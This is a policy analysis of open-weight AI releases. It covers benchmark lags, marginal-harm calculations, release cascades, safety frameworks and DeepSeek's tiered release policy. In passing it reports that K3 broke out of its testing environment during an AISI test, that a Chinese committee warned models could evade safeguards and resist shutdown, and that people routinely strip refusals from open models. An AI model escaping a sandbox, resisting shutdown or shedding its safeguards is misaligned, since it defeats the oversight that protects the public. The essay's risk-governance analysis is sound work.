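A host can act in minutes, but that is often too late. K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so someone with a connection of one gigabit per second can download them in a little over six hours. Deleting the files the next day would not stop anyone who had already downloaded them.

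Hosts would be more useful if they checked models before making them available. Hugging Face could not test three million models, but very few are large enough to matter, and it could hold those back until an outside tester had finished. This would catch careless developers, but a determined one could put the files on its own website or on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site in China.

The Chinese government has more influence over ModelScope than the US government does, and it wants Chinese models to spread. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire says the organisation's task is to spread Chinese AI abroad, but adds that it could also ration access. American and Chinese hosts acting together could keep a dangerous model away from most casual users.

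Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor, who says you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead. He is right that files can't be stopped this way, but someone who downloads a 2.8-terabyte file still needs a machine to run it on.

### The servers that run a very large model

K3's 2.8 terabytes would fill the memory of nearly 120 enthusiast graphics cards. Compressing each parameter to half a byte halves the total to 1.4 terabytes but reduces quality somewhat. An eight-chip B300 server has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory, so the compressed model fits on one server and the 2.8-terabyte version needs two. By Bloomberg's figures, the contract for one such server would have been worth about $450,000 at American rates.

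Buying a server that can run a large AI model is far beyond the means of most lone amateurs, though governments, companies and wealthy criminal groups can afford one. Others can rent a server for a few hours at a small fraction of the price, so control over the use of released weights depends on the companies that rent out servers. These companies can end a contract immediately, but those that rent out bare machines usually can't see what their customers run on them. To stop misuse, they would have to check who their customers are, which would also burden hospitals and universities that have good reasons to keep their work private.

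K3 can also run on cheaper machines, though slowly, because of its mixture-of-experts design. Somebody with enough computing power can use K3's outputs to train a much smaller model and publish it. The smaller model would be weaker overall, but it could retain much of one dangerous skill and run on a single machine outside any cloud company's control.

### Whether chip limits encourage open release

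Some critics think chip limits helped create the problem by giving companies a reason to release their weights. A company short of chips cannot serve the whole world from its own servers, but if it publishes its weights, foreign customers can run the model on hardware the company could not buy. Homeland Security Newswire argues that openness has worked for China under American export controls because it stimulated innovation at home and let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence.

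Moonshot fits this account, since it ran short of capacity the same month it published K3's weights. So does Alibaba, which runs its own large cloud and kept its newest flagship private. But Tencent also has a large cloud and published Hy4, and Amazon, which has better access to chips than any Chinese company, published Ergo. Chinese companies also wanted the trust and users that openness brings, so chip limits probably strengthened a preference that many would have had anyway. Lifting the limits might persuade a few to keep their weights private, but it would also help all of them train stronger models.

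### Acting before or after publication

Controls on chips, chip-making machines, cloud clusters and access to closed models can prevent the publication of a dangerous model's weights, an irreversible step. But whoever uses these controls has to decide before the model exists and can be tested, so the rules rely on rough substitutes for danger, such as nationality or the number of training operations.

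Limits on servers take effect only after a model's weights are published, and so do limits on hosting sites unless the sites check models first. By then testers can measure what the model does, so a restriction can cover just the weights that need one. However, the restriction slows the spread of those weights without ending it, and it is least effective against the best-funded misusers.

None of these measures directly stops a developer that has finished training on its own chips from publishing the model. A supplier could influence that decision by making future sales of chips or cloud services conditional on the customer not publishing any model above the threshold that hasn't passed an outside test. This would work like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, except that losing the means to train its next model could hurt a developer more than any fine.

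The condition would have to apply to American companies as well as Chinese ones, or it would work only as another export control. It would not influence a developer that did not expect to need the supplier again. The United States would therefore have the most influence while Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips, and would lose it by refusing to sell to them regardless of what they agreed to.

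## How much harm a second comparable release adds

Pacts, laws and controls on chips burden people who would never misuse a model. Once one dangerous model is public, the case for these restrictions depends on how much extra harm the next comparable model would do. Nobody has measured that harm directly. Researchers have measured how far apart models are in ability, and security companies have recorded how attackers use AI. Estimating the harm a second release adds from either kind of evidence requires assumptions, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

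### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag between open-weight and closed models shows how much new ability a leading closed developer would make public by releasing its best model's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It combined scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better.

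To decide whether a closed model was clearly better than an open one, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It treated the two as level if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous, because an open model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

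Epoch gives two reasons why even its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers that may serve them badly.

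The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty.

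AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders.

AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results, so they are not evidence that open models are equally close in biology. They also don't predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch and AISI used different tests, but the newer figure is a reason to doubt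 that the cyber gap is still shrinking.

CAISI, a US government testing body, has also measured the lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general ability matched GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, and its cyber ability matched Claude Opus 4.6's, from February 2026. The table gives both lags in months.

| Tester and date | What it tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
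| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

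A leading closed developer therefore can't claim that a comparable model is already public, though a developer whose new open model only matched GLM-5.3 could do so much more plausibly. But a lag in months is a poor measure of harm, because four months matter far more if models become able to do a dangerous task in that time than if they get slightly better at something they could already do.

### Why similar scores can hide different amounts of help

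CAISI's scores show how much the choice of benchmark matters. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits | 21.4 | no score | 40.7 | 57.2 |

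GLM-5.2 scores 1.5 points below Mythos Preview on science questions, a gap within the margin of error, but it scores well under half as much on building exploits. A developer can make almost any two strong models look comparable by picking a test on which all strong models do well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that other testers found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models, but they were testing how well it investigated attacks and found vulnerabilities.

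Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 show the same split between finding vulnerabilities and building attacks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 84.5 per cent on finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But in a six-hour test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. If Anthropic released Mythos 5's weights, a criminal who only wanted to find flaws would gain almost nothing over GLM-5.3, while one who needed working attacks might get nearly twice as many.

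OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it tested how dangerous malicious users could make its gpt-oss models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. These results look like good evidence that gpt-oss was a second comparable release.

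But the best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have had little room to show differences between them. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability. Developers have since published much stronger models, so these results are now useful mainly as a warning about method.

A small gap in score between two models can also become a large gap in how much they help a misuser who has to get many steps right. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each must work the first time. If an existing open model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a new model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent more often.

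A gap of 1.2 points would raise the success rate from 35 to 40 per cent, or about 14 per cent more successes. The effect is weaker when a misuser can easily retry a failed step, as hackers often can. It is stronger in a laboratory, where a failed step may waste weeks. If nearly everyone fails at a step no model can help with, such as getting a controlled pathogen, even a much better model adds few successes.

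Two models with equal scores can also differ because their developers left different material out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed dangerous material before training. Removing a whole scientific field seems to give lasting protection, even against people who tamper with the model afterwards, but removing a narrow topic does not. OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

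Refusals matter more when comparing an open model with a closed one. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons.

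CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks with no stated purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

These tests show that GLM-5.2 was not comparable to a hosted model of equal ability, because the hosted model would have refused some misusers' requests. They are much weaker evidence about how much harm a second open release adds, because misusers can remove the refusals from any open model.

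A weaker model can also add danger if it is cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the two companies' advertised prices. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could run it 38 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run, and might prefer it when looking for one badly defended company among thousands.

### What misuse of public models shows

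The clearest documented harm involves image generators. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also cite researchers who found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and note that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

This is strong evidence that open image models as a group added harm, since a company hosting a closed model can filter such requests and ban the people who make them. It doesn't show whether the fifth good image model added as much as the first. To find that out, investigators would need to record which model each offender used, and whether abuse rose after each release or the same offenders switched tools.

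The evidence on cyberattacks is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells protection against such attacks, reported in February that AI-enabled attacks had risen by 89 per cent. That headline figure does not distinguish open models from closed ones. It can also rise without any increase in victims, for example when a swindler who used to write his own emails starts using a chatbot.

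In August CrowdStrike reported that attackers were abusing companies' own AI services, and that one campaign had sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Attackers who can hijack a closed model have less need of an open one, so a further open release would add less harm. But hijacked access is a poor replacement for weights, because the company may notice a burst like that and cut it off.

An experiment by Epoch AI comes closer to measuring what one model makes possible. Mozilla's fixes for security flaws in Firefox become public before users receive the update. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

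If the same researchers gave those fixes to GLM-5.2 and it failed, the difference would show what GLM-5.3 had added for this kind of attack. If GLM-5.2 succeeded at $2,000 each, GLM-5.3 would have halved the price. GLM-5.3's result also sets a baseline for the next release. A new open model that did the same for $900 would add little to this danger, although it might add a lot to another.

### A calculation of the harm withholding prevents

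Let H be the yearly harm from having a dangerous capability publicly available. Let r be the share of that harm that existing public models already make possible, and let L be the time, in years, before somebody else publishes a full equivalent. If a developer withholds its model, the harm it prevents is:

harm prevented = (1 − r) × H × L

If nothing comparable is public (r = 0) and a rival catches up in four months (L = 1/3), withholding prevents H/3. If an existing model already provides 90 per cent of the effect and nobody closes the remaining gap for a year, withholding prevents H/10. If an existing model provides 90 per cent and a rival supplies the rest after four months, withholding prevents H/30.

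For H, the table uses Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons. The figures are expected deaths prevented and are rounded.

| Share already replaced | Rival matches in 4 months | Rival matches in 7 months | Nobody matches for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33,300 | 58,300 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 16,700 | 29,200 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 3,300 | 5,800 | 10,000 |
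| 99% | 330 | 580 | 1,000 |

Increasing the lag from four months to seven raises every figure by three-quarters, while increasing replacement from 90 to 99 per cent cuts every figure by nine-tenths. Whether the lag is four months or seven therefore matters much less than how much existing models already provide, but researchers have carefully measured only the lag.

Suppose a tester can establish only that the existing models replace between 80 and 99 per cent of the effect. Withholding for a year would then prevent between 1,000 and 20,000 expected deaths, so a supporter of withholding and someone who thinks it futile could accept the same evidence and still disagree by a factor of twenty. Benchmark scores won't narrow that range much. In the ten-step example above, the existing model scored 90 per cent on each step against the new model's 95, yet it replaced only 58 per cent of the new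 model's successes.

The calculation also assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate and that the developer's choice doesn't affect when defenders are ready or what rivals do. It leaves out the benefits of publishing, which also shrink when a similar model is already available.

If the true H were 10,000, every figure would be a tenth as large. For a model whose only danger was hacking, someone would have to estimate H separately, probably in money.

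We can't settle how much harm a second release adds from the record of attacks, because most of the expected deaths come from rare disasters. An expected 3,300 deaths is roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. If developers published such a model and nothing happened for ten years, that would be almost no evidence against the estimate.

### How small additions become a large one

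A developer usually compares its model with those already public. Suppose five developers publish in turn, and each release raises the existing risk by 10 per cent. Each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, but together they raise the risk by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). After ten such releases, the risk is 2.6 times its original level.

The first *International AI Safety Report* warned about many small increases in risk. When each release raises harm by the same percentage, later releases also add more harm than earlier ones. If yearly harm began at 100,000, the first release would add 10,000 and the fifth about 14,600, although both developers would report a 10 per cent increase.

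The total risk grows much more slowly if the models largely duplicate one another. If the first release adds 10 per cent and each later one adds half as much as the one before, five releases raise the risk by about 21 per cent, and further ones add almost nothing. People who think withholding is futile are in effect assuming a pattern like this.

Measurements of ability fit the compounding version better. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months from early 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. Closed models improved greatly over that time, so an almost constant lag means open models improved nearly as fast, and each generation could do things the last could not. Epoch AI also found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. A small model that repeats an old ability still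 adds something if many more people can run it.

Greater ability to cause harm does not necessarily lead to more harm, and defences also improve. If software makers fixed flaws faster than open models improved at exploiting them, the total risk could fall even though each release added a little. The 10 per cent in the example is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for any release.

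A regulator could catch the accumulation by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models that were public on a certain date. If the limit were 15 per cent above the baseline, the first of the five releases would pass and the second, which takes the total to 21 per cent, would not. This is harsh on the second developer, whose model adds no more than the first one did, and it can't undo the first release. A regulator could therefore use the fixed baseline to track how the total is growing, and the comparison with current models to judge what stopping one release would achieve.

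### Measuring the difference between two releases

The most direct measurement would be a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit people with the skills of the misuser they worry about and give them a harmless task that needs the same abilities as a dangerous one. One group would have only the internet and ordinary tools. A second would also have the best existing open models, and a third would have all of these and the new model, with safeguards removed. The difference in success between the second and third groups would show how much the new release helps.

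The answer would depend on whom the researchers recruited. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the misuser before they test, using six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisation
- infrastructure
- money
- time

A new model might greatly help an undergraduate with a month to spare but not help a state laboratory at all. A developer that chose which misuser to consider after seeing the results could therefore report either a large effect or none.

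Trials like this can detect only large additions. Suppose 20 per cent of people succeed with existing models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about 80 people in each group. To detect a rise to 22 per cent, one of the 10 per cent additions above, they need about 6,500 in each group. Nobody is likely to run a trial that size for every release.

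A developer could therefore run a trial with 80 people per group, find no significant difference, and announce that its model adds nothing, even though the trial was too small to detect the kind of increase that accumulates over several releases. This is another reason to keep a fixed baseline. Five such increases would raise the success rate from 20 to about 32 per cent, and a trial comparing the newest model with that baseline would need only about 200 people per group to detect the difference.

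Even a very good trial measures only how much a model helps an attacker, while harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Investigators of cyberattacks could provide some of the missing evidence by recording which model an attacker used and whether an older one would have been enough, though a model run on a private machine leaves them little to examine. For pandemics, there will be no useful record of attacks unless a catastrophic one has already happened, so any estimate will rest on trials and on guesses about how many people would try.

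Researchers could settle the question soonest for attacks on software, because the tests need no volunteers and use real programs. They could repeat Epoch's Firefox experiment with each leading open model, using the same fixes and budget, and publish how many attacks each model built and what they cost. At GLM-5.3's prices, six attacks cost about $6,000 per model.

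## Whether releases and restraint spread between rivals

The formula for the harm that withholding prevents assumes that rivals' plans are fixed. If one developer's release leads others to publish sooner, the release causes more harm than its own marginal risk. If withholding also makes rivals more cautious, it prevents more harm than the formula estimates.

A release cascade is a run of releases in which each one makes the next easier to justify or harder to resist. Dates alone can't prove that one has happened, because companies working on the same problem often publish within weeks of each other. Proof also requires evidence of what the later company would have done if the earlier one had kept its weights private. The best evidence is usually the later company's previous plans, the material it built on and what its staff said at the time.

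### How one release can lead to another

After a rival releases a model, the next release adds less risk, so the same test results that led a developer to withhold a model in June could support releasing it in July.

A rival's release can also reduce what a company would lose by publishing its own weights. Suppose a company earns 10 from selling access to a closed model. Publishing the weights would end that revenue and bring a gain worth 5 in users and influence, so the company keeps the weights private. Then a rival publishes a comparable model, customers leave, and revenue from access falls to 3. The gain from publishing might also fall, say to 4, because the rival has already won some of the users. But 4 is still more than 3, so the company now does better by publishing.

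Developers can also build new models from the weights their rivals publish. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models, made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. If Meta and Alibaba had kept those weights private, DeepSeek would have needed small models of its own first.

How far a cascade of releases spreads depends on how many rivals each developer waits for before publishing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 using the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot. Suppose developer A will publish whatever the others do, B will publish once one rival has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A's release leads B to publish, those two releases lead C to publish, and eventually all five do. If B instead waited for two rivals, only A would publish, although the developers'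 attitudes would be almost the same. One cautious developer can therefore stop a cascade or make no difference to it, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Safety frameworks that allow for rivals' releases

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which define dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each requires. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the passage.

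A high-risk model with published weights would usually meet OpenAI's condition for lowering its safeguards, because its developer can't monitor or block the people who download it. The check on overall risk also gets easier to pass as rivals publish more. If OpenAI's promise to stay more protective means more protective than the rival, it limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer would still determine that limit. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, if OpenAI's safeguards stood at 8 and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 2, OpenAI could go down to 3 but not to 2.

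Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little risk itself. If it lowered them, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

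Meta built the comparison with rivals into its risk thresholds instead of adding a clause. Its 2025 framework reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model would not meet that threshold if a rival had already published a model that enabled the same attack.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applied the framework and required stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. Moonshot AI had by then published Kimi K3 and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, so OpenAI was adding protections when it might have cited its rivals as a reason to relax them.

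### GPT-2 and Llama

OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published smaller versions in stages. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built his own copy of the largest version and intended to publish it. He decided against it after discussions with OpenAI's staff and others. In August, two master's students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy that they said had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November.

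OpenAI's work clearly led to the Brown copy, since the students set out to replicate GPT-2. OpenAI had not yet published the full model's weights, so describing a withheld model was enough to prompt a release. Whether the copy led OpenAI to publish is less clear. OpenAI was already releasing GPT-2 in stages and had reported no strong evidence of misuse, so it would probably have released the full model anyway, although the copy left it little reason to wait. Leahy's change of mind shows that argument can persuade a developer to hold back, but his restraint protected the public only until the Brown students published their copy about two months later.

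In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights online, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In July Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses. According to Meta's paper on Llama 2, training began in January, so the leak did not start that project. The leak may have influenced the decision to release the models, though Meta had already released a family of language models in 2022.

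In April 2023 a group of organisations responded to Llama by starting RedPajama, a project to recreate its training data so that anyone could build a similar model without Meta's licence restrictions. They worked from a design Meta had described in a paper, so they could have done this even if Llama's weights had not leaked.

### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

There is better evidence that DeepSeek changed a rival's decision. It published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed commercial use and modification. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes R1 as matching OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. Nvidia's shares fell 18 per cent on 27 January, cutting its market value by $589 billion, then rose about 9 per cent the next day.

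On 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about publishing weights. Altman replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and changing it was not the company's highest priority. At the end of March, OpenAI announced a plan for an open-weight model. On 5 August it published gpt-oss, its first release of a major language model's weights since GPT-2.

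Altman said in March 2025 that OpenAI had been considering an open-weight model for a long time. OpenAI also faced pressure from other competitors. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in January that Moonshot AI had a reasoning model competing with o1, and Meta's open models were already popular. R1 probably led OpenAI to release gpt-oss sooner, but it might have released something similar later even without R1.

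Baidu changed its position even more clearly. Its founder, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better, but on 14 February 2025 the company announced that it would open-source its next Ernie models at the end of June. This reversal, within weeks of a rival's release, is better evidence of a cascade than a release by a company that was already publishing regularly.

The R1 case also shows that a cascade can add models without adding much danger. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as existing open models, and OpenAI kept its best models closed. If a release prompts only weaker ones, the strongest published model stays the same.

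### What followed Kimi K3

After Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Tencent and Amazon all released strong open models by 1 December. Most of these companies were already publishing open models, so K3 may not have prompted their releases.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on its own earlier base model, so it did not need K3's weights. It also delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for safety reviews, which a company rushing to answer a rival would be unlikely to do. Amazon is a more plausible case, since it had published nothing comparable and compared Ergo directly with Moonshot's K3.1 Pro at launch. But by 3 August, a week after K3's weights came out, it had signed the open letter favouring open weights. K3 may have strengthened Amazon's interest in publishing, but the dates don't show that K3 created that interest.

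K3 also led to more caution. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it broke out of its testing environment, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers said the escape showed that K3 lacked cybersecurity controls. K3 was large enough to fall under the export controls that Beijing proposed in October. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of K3.1 Pro before releasing it in November.

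### Chinese developers hold back hacking abilities

Tencent did the same with Hy4, and Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were weaker at attack but better at defence. Alibaba went further and kept its flagship's weights private. These companies acted separately, and none has published a promise to continue.

A company can remove material about attacks from its training data, but the restraint is only partial. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called this approach a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Someone who downloads the weights can still train the model on that material if they have the data, skill and computing power.

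In October, SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Only about 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, came with published safety test results, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

Of these companies, only DeepSeek has published detailed conditions for releasing weights. On 3 December it posted a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). Before releasing a model, it will test for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its testers will ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the risk acceptable. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it will repeat the tests without the protections that run on its own servers.

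DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference groups, which 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describes as the strongest models anyone can download and the world's leading controlled-access models. It does this separately for each danger and ignores overall rankings. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish its weights once it passes the applicable safety tests.
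- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but is weaker than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to a "red line", a level of risk it considers unacceptable. It must also apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek will not publish its weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin below the red line, which it must document internally.

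The two boundaries move whenever another developer releases a stronger model. Suppose scores on Z.ai's test of building attacks set them at 130, for GLM-5.3, and 247, for the closed Mythos 5, and DeepSeek was considering three models of its own.

| Score of DeepSeek's model | Tier now (boundaries 130 and 247) | After a rival publishes weights scoring 200 | After a closed developer also launches a model scoring 300 |
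|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| 210 | L2 | L2 | L2 |
| 260 | L3 | L3 | L2 |

DeepSeek now needs a red-line analysis and its committee's approval to publish the model that scores 160. After the rival's release, the model would fall into the lowest tier and need neither, although it would be just as capable of building attacks. DeepSeek uses the red-line analysis to judge how much danger is too much, regardless of what else is available.

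Closed developers can also loosen the policy, as the last column shows. A company that sells access to a stronger model raises the score at which DeepSeek's strictest tier begins, even if it withholds the weights. A developer can therefore influence what others publish without releasing its own weights.

Widening the lowest tier can do only limited harm, at least when the models cost about the same to run. A model in L1 is weaker than one people can already download, so publishing it can't raise the level of the strongest open model. That level rises only when DeepSeek approves a model from a higher tier or another developer publishes one. DeepSeek in effect lets the least cautious developer set its boundary, but its own L1 releases don't raise that boundary.

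According to 程, DeepSeek's assessors have to record a model's cumulative contribution to each risk as well as its marginal one. This could catch a long series of small increases if the committee treated the total as a reason to refuse a release. The committee will have a lot of discretion, because DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's own teams, though it can invite outside experts.

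DeepSeek compares models separately for each danger, so a rival's restraint in one area can also keep DeepSeek's boundary there low. If Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro to build attacks and the model had overtaken GLM-5.3, DeepSeek could have published stronger hacking models from its lowest tier. By reducing K3.1 Pro's ability to build attacks, Moonshot may have kept DeepSeek's cyberattack rules stricter, intentionally or not.

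### Why these companies became more cautious

Government pressure is the explanation that best fits the cuts in hacking ability. Beijing's draft of 16 October would ban exports of certain attack tools, and companies cut the ability named in it. Actualno reports that in September a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. In November, a Chinese planning official said the country intended to build security measures into AI development.

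The timing is less conclusive. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only 19 days after the draft appeared. That might have been enough time to adjust the last stage of training, but not to remove material from the data and train such a large model from scratch. If Moonshot did retrain from scratch, it either had early notice of the draft or had decided to do so before the draft appeared. Z.ai's safety reviews in August also came before the draft.

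Even if government pressure is the explanation, Beijing may be seeking strategic advantage rather than safety. Charles Li, an analyst at the research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that China increasingly views hacking capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that aim might let companies keep strong models for use at home, and might stop restricting exports if it wanted more foreign users.

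Revenue explains Alibaba's decision better than Tencent's or Moonshot's. Alibaba can sell access to its private flagship through its own cloud, while publishing a small model keeps developers interested. Weakening a published model's hacking ability brings in no such revenue. DeepSeek could also profit from withholding, because corporate customers might come to depend more on its cloud service, according to Inc. Russia. Under the policy, DeepSeek approves hosted access and weights separately (Exame, 2026), so it could sell access to a model it considered too risky to publish. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) thought it uncertain whether Chinese companies could keep turning the popularity of open weights into viable businesses, which gives those companies another reason to reconsider publishing weights.

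DeepSeek may also have imitated American companies. 刘 places its policy beside OpenAI's account of its safety measures on 18 November and Dario Amodei's call on 30 November for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek could hardly have written the policy in response to announcements made 15 days and 3 days earlier, and it had already commissioned an outside assessment of one of its models, published by Concordia AI on 25 November. But it may have learned from older American frameworks. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

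European law may have been a closer model for DeepSeek's policy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same four dangers as DeepSeek, but includes nuclear and radiological weapons along with chemical and biological ones. Under the code, companies should also base release decisions on whether systemic risks are acceptable, and DeepSeek promises not to go ahead when they are not. The similarity does not prove that DeepSeek was preparing for European enforcement, but it means the policy can't be treated simply as a response to American restraint.

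Companies can copy their rivals' safety frameworks without becoming much more cautious. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score only 54 per cent. The median score was about 18 per cent.

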